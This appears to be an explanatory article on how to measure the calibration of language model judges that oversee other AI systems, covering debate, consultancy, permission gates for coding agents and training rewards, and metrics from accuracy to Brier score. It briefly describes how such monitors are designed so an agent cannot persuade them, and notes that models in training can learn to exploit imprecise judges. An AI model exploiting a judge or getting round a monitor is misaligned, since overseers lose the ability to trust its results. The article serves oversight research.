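# Measuring how well calibrated language model judges are when they oversee other AI systems

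## What does a language model judge do as an overseer, and what does calibration mean for it?

A language model judge is a language model that assesses another model's answer or action and gives a verdict, usually with a number for how confident it is. People can also act as judges, and much of the research compares them with language models. The judge acts as an overseer when its verdict has consequences, such as whether the other model may go ahead with an action or what it learns in training.

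Developers use models for this work partly because there is too much of it for people to do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a computer, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated judge blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and because every planted command was dangerous, the study measures missed dangers but not false alarms. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests, which suggests fatigue.

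The other reason is ability. Human feedback is only useful for training if it is accurate, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that it will have to stay accurate even as AI systems pass expert level on important tasks. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and they usually study it by having a weaker model judge a stronger one, as a stand-in for a person judging a system that knows more than they do.

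Judges of either kind make mistakes, so it matters whether they are less confident when they are wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that if two models are each right 90% of the time but only one reports low confidence on its errors, that one is more useful. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration results.

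### Three jobs

In a debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of a strong model a science-fiction story and a comprehension question with two candidate answers. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and a software tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The judge, which never saw the story, then read the transcript and chose an answer.

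In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, and the judge did not know which was which. Model judges chose correctly in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 48% when they had no help.

Forcing a model to defend a wrong answer half the time is artificial, so Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer. Judges were about equally convinced when that answer was right and when it was wrong. This is a concern for ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

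Debate does not reliably make a model judge more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was just short of conventional statistical significance.

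**Gating and escalating.** In this role, the judge decides whether a model's actions go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original form of the judge from the tester study. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates, which means passing the decision up, in this case to the user.

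OpenAI does something similar while it trains and tests its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that use little compute pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more, and the most serious alarms go to staff. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

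A language model judge can **supply a training reward**. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes two ways of scoring. Simple rules or test cases can score tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model itself acts as judge, guided by written rubrics.

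Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that language model judges are often imprecise and that a model in training can learn to exploit them. Accepting a wrong answer also does more damage than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

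### Cases, probabilities and outcomes

A *case* is a single answer or action for the judge to assess. The judge gives a probability *p* that the answer is correct. The outcome *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the test set with *y* = 1.

For a gate, "correct" means that the action is safe to run. For a debate, take one of the two answers, call it A, and let *p* be the probability that A is right. Some judges report confidence in their own verdict instead, and this needs converting: a confidence of 0.8 that an answer is wrong is a *p* of 0.2. (The number itself may come from text that the model writes or from the probability it assigns to a verdict word, and the choice turns out to matter.)

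A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among all the cases where it says 0.8, about 80% of the answers should be correct, and likewise for every other value it uses. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) puts the condition formally, and in the present notation it reads

P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *x*) = *x*, for every value *x* that the judge gives.

A single case can't show whether a judge is well calibrated. If a judge assigns a 0.8 probability to an answer being correct and the answer is wrong, the judge may still be perfectly calibrated.

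The standard way to check is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Suppose that a judge assesses 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, and only ever uses four values:

| Stated *p* | Cases | Correct answers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |

In a plot with the first column on the horizontal axis and the last on the vertical, a calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's two middle points do, but it is overconfident at both ends. The point for 0.9 lies well below the diagonal because only 70% of those answers were correct, and the point for 0.1 lies above it because 30% were correct.

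Many published diagrams plot confidence in the verdict instead of *p*. Overconfidence always appears below the diagonal in these diagrams, so readers need to know which quantity is plotted to interpret the curve. The same judge would have one point for its 60 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, of which 70% were right, and another for its 40 verdicts at 0.6, of which 60% were right.

Real judges use many different confidence values, so researchers group similar ones into bins and plot one point per bin. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) criticizes how often they choose the bins ad hoc. Small bins are also noisy. If the true rate of correct answers at 0.9 were 90%, a bin of 30 cases would contain 21 or fewer correct answers only about once in 500 tries, so the gap in the example is probably real. Five cases would be too few to tell. Summary figures such as the Brier score and the expected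 calibration error reduce the results to one number in different ways.

### Accuracy, ranking, agreement and averages

The example also shows that better calibration need not mean better accuracy or ranking. If the judge accepts an answer when *p* is above 0.5, it is right in 66 of the 100 cases. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 and every 0.1 to 0.3 makes the judge perfectly calibrated on these cases without changing any verdicts, so its accuracy is still 66%. The order of the cases, from most to least likely correct, also stays the same. Measures of ranking such as AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, depend only on that order, so they do not change either.

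Conversely, a judge that gave all 100 answers a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated if half of them were correct, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Agreement with human raters doesn't establish that a judge is accurate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time while also favouring longer answers and their own output. The humans may also be wrong. In Anthropic's tester study, the published counts imply that the automated judge and the testers made the same decision on only 247 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 23%. The judge did very badly on agreement, even though its decisions reflected the actual danger far better than the testers' did.

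Much work on model judges uses "calibration" in a different and easily confused sense, to mean adjusting a judge's *average* score to match human scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of a system's answers that are correct when the judge is imperfect. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 60% of all answers, then 50% of the answers must be correct, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The first two acceptance rates come from a set of human-labelled answers, called the "calibration set". *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews several such estimators, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "score calibration" to mean correcting judges that consistently score higher or lower than people do.

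These steps are sensible, but they can leave the individual probabilities as bad as before. The judge in the table has an average *p* of exactly 0.50, equal to the base rate, yet it is wrong 30% of the time when it gives 0.9. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives a real example, using workers' ratings as the target and counting a rating of 7 or more as acceptance. Scores adjusted to predict the average rating gave estimates of the share of acceptable responses that were off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Fitting acceptance probabilities directly reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points. But a constant prediction that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well, so a correct average is no evidence that the scores are informative.

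From here on, "calibration" means only the match between a judge's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

### Where the correct verdicts come from

Every measure so far needs *y*, the ground truth, so experimenters choose cases where somebody already knows the answer. Kenton and colleagues used exam-style datasets with answer keys, keeping the correct option and one random wrong one. Khan and colleagues used questions about a story hidden from the judge. People who had read the story without a time limit had all picked the same correct answer, so the experimenters knew it. Elasky and colleagues ran test cases on programs for 976 competition problems and checked 120 visual puzzles against hidden solutions. These labels can still be wrong, since a faulty program sometimes passes its tests.

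Real oversight mostly has no such answer key. No unit test can check a short story or a plan for an experiment, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define "correct" an unsolved problem for open-ended answers. Even when "correct" can be defined, examples may be scarce. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions to test its gate on but only 52 real dangerous ones, because each required an agent to attempt something harmful in a live session and someone to notice. The 17% miss rate is therefore based on about nine misses, and a simple binomial calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. Khan and colleagues expect no ground truth at all for systems that surpass every expert.

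So researchers measure calibration where the answers are known and hope that it carries over to where they are not. That hope needs more support than it usually gets, because calibration is a property of a judge *on a given set of cases*. Khan and colleagues found their human judges better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, with the questions coming from the same dataset. (Part of their evidence is a lower Brier score, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, so the comparison is not a pure one.)

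A change in the base rate alone can change a judge's calibration. The judge in the table gives a score of 0.9 to 42% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. If those rates stay fixed, 70% of the answers it scores 0.9 are correct at a base rate of 0.5, but only 37% are correct at a base rate of 0.2. On Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, the consultant picked the right answer 88% of the time. At that base rate, 94% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, so the judge is slightly underconfident at that score instead of overconfident.

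In practice the behaviour would change. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had chosen than against wrong answers it had been told to defend, probably because the questions that fool a strong consultant are harder than average. A judge that supplies a training reward faces a harder problem still, because the model in training keeps shifting its answers towards whatever the judge scores highly.

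## What does accuracy reveal about a judge, and what does it miss?

Most debate experiments do not measure calibration. They report accuracy, which is the share of cases where the judge reaches the right verdict.

That follows from what debate was supposed to do. As Khan and colleagues describe the original proposal, a person or weaker model should judge answers more accurately after reading the arguments on both sides. Kenton and colleagues add a reason to do with training. The theory behind debate only promises accurate supervision once the debaters have finished training against the judge, and such training is expensive. They ran untrained debaters instead and took the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful its verdicts would be as a training signal. (Whether it is a good proxy is disputed.)

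Accuracy measures how often an overseer who simply acted on the judge's verdict would be right. It is also convenient because it requires only a verdict, which allows direct comparison between people and models. With two candidate answers, a judge that guesses scores 50% on average.

Accuracy ignores confidence, so a verdict at 0.51 counts the same as the same verdict at 0.99. Elasky and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote a program that failed when the input was zero, and a second model pointed this out. The judge then described a special case for zero that the program didn't contain, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. At 0.51, the same mistake might have gone to a person for review. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists a human judge "calibrated enough to be able to avoid costly mistakes" as one goal of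 debate, and accuracy cannot show whether debate achieves that.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a judge agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. Its verdicts then contain no information about which answers are right. If the consultant is right in half the cases, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as random guessing. If the consultant is right in 90% of cases, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and a judge that always agreed would get 90%.

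This matters a lot in open consultancy, where the base rate is how often the consultant is right, but little when the experimenter assigns consultants the right answer half the time.

### Separating the two kinds of error

The remedy is to measure correct and wrong answers separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If *b* is the base rate, then

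accuracy = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × specificity.

*Balanced accuracy* gives the two kinds of answer equal weight, whatever their numbers:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

A judge that agrees with 90% of answers, whether or not they are correct, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when half the answers are correct.

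Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this measure from a practical problem at Meta, where researchers use judges to compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. Here sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags. If a model breaks the rule at a true rate *x*, the judge flags a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

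Now take two models whose true rates differ by Δ*x*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Δ*y* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δ*x*.

The quantity in brackets is Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If *J* is 0.5, a real gap of 10 percentage points between two models appears as 5 points in the judge's results, and if *J* is 0, no gap appears.

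In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, 89.5% to 84.7%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 80.7% to 74.6%. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so many of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy could be smaller among judges that people would seriously consider using.

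Balanced accuracy isn't always the right guide, even for their purpose. In their second example, one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, while the other catches 20% and wrongly flags none. They call the first judge better because it has the higher *J*, but its false alarms also add noise. At the example's violation rate of 20%, the difference the second judge measures between two similar models is about 16% larger relative to its sampling error. Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit a developer who thinks that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

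### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Running the same equation backwards gives the general formula for the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

estimated share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge in the earlier example of this correction had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 42% of all its answers. If 95% are correct, the judge accepts 87%. The raw score is therefore too high for the weak model and too low for the strong one, and the formula recovers the true values of 20% and 95%.

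The corrected estimate can be very uncertain when human labels are limited. In the earlier example, the estimate was 50%. With 100 labelled answers of each kind, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an approximate 95% interval of 41% to 59%, however many answers the judge scores. Using 200 human labels on a random sample, without the judge, would give a narrower interval of 43% to 57%.

The correction therefore beats using the human labels alone only when the judge is fairly good. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

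*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the judge is usually the weaker model.

The correction's one real advantage is that it allows the base rate to differ between the labelled answers and the new ones. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the human labels and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method gives more precise estimates than the correction in large samples when both sets of answers come from the same population. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the base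 rate changes, while their correction does not.

However, their method requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

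This happened because the judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

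Balanced accuracy stays the same when only the base rate changes, but it shifts when the answers come from a different source or when the wrong answers become harder or easier to spot.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues encountered the problem of unequal mixes when they compared debate with open consultancy. In their debates, one model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model acts as a critic and decides whether it agrees. Both argue their positions, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution. Consultancy has no critic.

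The solutions were correct between about 60% and 74% of the time, and consultancy made judges more inclined to accept them. Because accuracy rewards that inclination when most solutions are correct, the study reported macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for acceptances is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct answers accepted, *FP* the number of wrong answers accepted and *FN* the number of correct answers rejected. It takes no account of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 fixes this by averaging it with the equivalent score for rejections.

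*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on macro-F1 for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for two. When the results were presented on the forum LessWrong, Julian Michael, who had run earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, so debate could look better merely because it makes judges agree less often. In his example, two judges guess at random on balanced cases. The one that says "yes" half the time scores 0.5, and the one that says "yes" 90% of the time scores 0.18.

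The second figure is wrong. For the judge that says "yes" 90% of the time, half the acceptances are correct and 90% of correct answers are accepted, which gives an F1 of 0.64. The F1 for rejections is 0.17. The average is 0.40. (The figure of 0.18 is what one gets from the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which are this judge's sensitivity and specificity.)

His point still holds after the correction, though. Both judges are useless, yet their macro-F1 scores differ by 10 points, almost as much as the gains the study reported.

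The authors accepted that this was a flaw and calculated how much it mattered for one of the three successful pairs. The judge accepted 86.4% of solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so the change in acceptance rate alone is worth about 1 point out of 14. They also published the differences in accuracy and balanced accuracy. The gains from debate, in percentage points, were:

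| Task | Debater / judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

On all three measures, debate helped the first three pairs, and the differences for the last two are within sampling error. Accuracy makes the gains look smaller, most of all for the larger Qwen pair. According to the paper's error counts, that pair's judge was right about 80% of the time after consultancy, but accepting every solution would have scored 74%. The judge rejected only about 39% of the wrong solutions after consultancy and about 67% after debate, while its sensitivity stayed at about 95%. Only a quarter of the solutions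 were wrong, so this large improvement raised accuracy by less than 8 points.

According to the paper's own counts, the Opus judge rejected about 14% of solutions and scored about 70%. These figures contradict the paper's claim, made to show how accuracy can mislead, that the judge always agreed with the consultant and so scored 60.8%.

The results are less consistent on mathematics problems, which the authors added later. For the larger Qwen pair, the updated post implies a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1, but the reply to Michael gives gains of only 2.5 points in accuracy and 6.3 in balanced accuracy. The choice of measure alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the figures may cover different sets of problems.

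The judge's instructions and ability mattered more than the choice of measure. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. Using a stronger judge cut the gain to 3.3 points, and making both changes left a gain of 1.9 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. They tested only five pairs of models, so this explanation is plausible but not established. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done some real checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. A single critique gave the judge most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

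### What AUROC adds

Sensitivity and specificity still treat an acceptance at 0.51 like one at 0.99. They describe the judge at a single *threshold*, the probability above which it accepts an answer. Consider again the judge from the earlier table, which assessed 50 correct and 50 wrong answers:

| Accept if *p* is at least | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 18% |
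| 0.6 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 58% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the second column against the third, with added points for accepting nothing and accepting everything. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

This judge's AUROC is 0.684. If the judge gave only verdicts, accepting answers at a confidence of 0.6 or above, its AUROC would be 0.66, the same as its balanced accuracy. The finer confidence levels therefore add only about 0.02. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't change with the base rate of correct answers, as long as the judge's scores for correct answers and its scores for wrong answers are each distributed as before.

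AUROC is a good measure of whether a judge's confidence can be used to sort answers, for instance to decide which ones a person should check first. It requires scores, so it is of little use for a judge that gives only verdicts. It also averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate blocking only 1% of harmless actions needs to know how many dangerous ones the judge catches at that setting, and a judge with a higher AUROC may catch fewer of them than a judge with a lower one.

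AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal poor calibration. Suppose the judge in the table replaced its four values, from highest to lowest, with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Its AUROC would still be 0.684, but it would give every answer at least a 96% chance of being correct, even though half are wrong.

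## What do the Brier score, its parts and log loss measure?

Testing a judge's probabilities requires a score that compares each one with the outcome, which accuracy and AUROC don't do. Some natural scores of this kind reward exaggerated confidence.

Selecting judges for a small absolute gap between *p* and *y* would favor those that claim to be certain. If a judge believes an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, its expected gap is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 when it reports 0.8, but only 0.2 when it reports 1.

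A *proper scoring rule* doesn't have this flaw. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a judge that believes the probability is 0.8 can expect the same accuracy whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99.

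Much of this theory comes from weather forecasting. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, writes that researchers first thought of scores as a way to reward human experts for giving honest probabilities. The mathematics is the same when a model produces the probabilities.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)² over all cases, so lower is better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, prove in a few lines that it is strictly proper. If the judge believes that the answer is correct with probability *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is

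*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), does not depend on the report *p*. The term before it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the best expected score.

A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 0.5 every time gives exactly 0.25, and picking numbers at random between 0 and 1 gives 0.333 on average. (Some papers add up the squared errors for "correct" and "incorrect", which doubles all these figures.)

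### Four judges

Suppose that four judges assess the same 100 answers, of which 50 are correct.

| Judge | Probabilities given, with the correct answers in each group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.95 (40 of 50), 0.05 (10 of 50) | 80% |
| Softened | 0.8 (40 of 50), 0.2 (10 of 50) | 80% |
| Base-rate | 0.5 (50 of 100) | 50%, by tossing a coin |
| Discerning | 0.96 (24 of 25), 0.64 (16 of 25), 0.36 (9 of 25), 0.04 (1 of 25) | 80% |

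The softened judge gives the same verdicts as the extreme judge but with less confidence. The discerning judge is also right 80% of the time, but it separates the cases where it is nearly sure from those where it is less sure.

The extreme judge's 80 right verdicts each have a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and its 20 wrong ones each have 0.95² = 0.9025, which gives a Brier score of 0.1825. The softened judge scores 0.16, the base-rate judge 0.25 and the discerning judge 0.1344. This ranking is sensible, but the scores alone don't show whether the extreme judge does worse than the discerning one because its probabilities are too extreme or because they distinguish the cases less well.

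### Splitting the score into three terms

Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) separates the two by grouping all cases with the same stated probability. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all cases, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *q*ₖ the fraction of its answers that are correct. Let *b* be the base rate. The derivation below follows *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).

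Within one group, the algebra is the same as in the proof above, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. The mean squared error is (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), and averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ).

Since *b* = Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ, the second sum equals *b*(1 − *b*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)². Therefore

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*),

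or, in words, Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The *reliability term* is the average squared gap between the probability the judge stated and how often the event happened when the judge stated that probability. Despite the term's name, a lower value is better, and a calibrated judge has a reliability term of 0.

The *resolution term* is higher when the groups differ more in how often their answers are correct. It doesn't involve *p*ₖ, so a judge that sorted answers into "red" and "blue" piles would have the same resolution as one that gave the same two piles sensible probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows that this term is the variance of the judge's probabilities after each one is replaced with its group's observed frequency.

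The *uncertainty term* is the score of a judge that always gives the base rate. It depends only on the test set, so it is the same for every judge.

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Softened | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 0 | 0.1156 | 0.25 | 0.1344 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the reliability and resolution terms without sums over groups. Recalibrating a judge means replacing each probability it gives with the frequency observed when it gives that probability. The reliability term is how much this lowers the Brier score, and the resolution term is how much lower the recalibrated judge's score is than the base-rate judge's. Recalibrating the extreme judge produces the softened one, so the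 extreme judge's reliability term is 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225 and its resolution term is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the uncertainty term cancels when two judges assess the same answers. The gap between the judges' Brier scores is then the sum of their differences in calibration and resolution. The discerning judge beats the extreme judge by 0.0481, of which 0.0225 comes from better calibration and 0.0256 from better resolution.

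Scores from different test sets are much harder to compare. If 90% of the answers are correct, the uncertainty term is only 0.09, and a judge can score 0.09 without looking at the answers by reporting 90% for each one. A judge that scores 0.10 on this set does worse than that, even though its score is lower than the discerning judge's 0.1344. A common remedy is the *skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the judge's Brier score to the base-rate judge's. It is 0.27 for the extreme judge, 0.36 for the softened judge, 0.46 for the discerning judge, and negative for the judge that scored 0.10.

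A judge can rank answers fairly well and still have a poor Brier score. The judge from the first reliability table, which used 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.684, but its Brier score is 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Its reliability term of 0.024 cancels most of its resolution term of 0.028.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models results from biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses in the test set were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The models were assessing hypotheses rather than another model's answers,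 but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge. On a balanced test set, a score near 0.25 means that the reliability term is nearly as large as the resolution term.

### What softening cannot do

Replacing every 0.95 with 0.8 and every 0.05 with 0.2 corrects the extreme judge's fault, turning it into the softened judge and lowering its Brier score by 0.0225. Further relabelling cannot lower the score any more. Bröcker proves that a function of a judge's scores cannot have more resolution than the scores themselves, and that replacing each score with its observed frequency gives the best result possible for any such function.

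To match the discerning judge, the extreme judge would have to split its 50 cases at 0.95 into one half with 24 correct answers and another with 16. But it gives all 50 the same number, so its output doesn't show how to split them. Anyone can turn the discerning judge's output into the softened judge's by replacing 0.96 and 0.64 with 0.8, since 40 of the 50 answers given those numbers are correct, and replacing 0.36 and 0.04 with 0.2. This lowers resolution by 0.0256.

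Zhu and Ebert also say in their guidance on checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. A correction that also used other information, such as the subject of the question, could improve resolution, but it would then be doing some of the judging.

A better-informed judge can still have a worse Brier score. Suppose a judge sorted the answers exactly as the discerning judge does but gave the four groups probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01. Its reliability term would be 0.034 and its Brier score 0.169, slightly worse than the softened judge's 0.16. Someone comparing only the total scores would pick the softened judge, but looking at the separate terms would lead them to pick the overconfident judge and correct its probabilities, which would lower its score to 0.134.

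### Expected calibration error

Most papers on language models report calibration as the *expected calibration error* (ECE). With the same groups as before,

ECE = Σ *w*ₖ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|.

ECE differs from the reliability term only in using the absolute gap instead of the squared one, which makes it easier to interpret. The extreme judge's ECE of 0.15 means its probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average.

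The other three judges all have an ECE of exactly 0, so ECE does not distinguish the discerning judge from the base-rate judge, which knows nothing about any particular answer. ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, because a judge that knows the base rate can get a perfect score by reporting that rate every time, whatever it believes about each answer.

So the judge with the lowest calibration error may not be the best one. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model on their task. The version with the best Brier score (0.177) and the best AUROC (0.820) had about twice the calibration error of the other versions (0.066 against 0.032).

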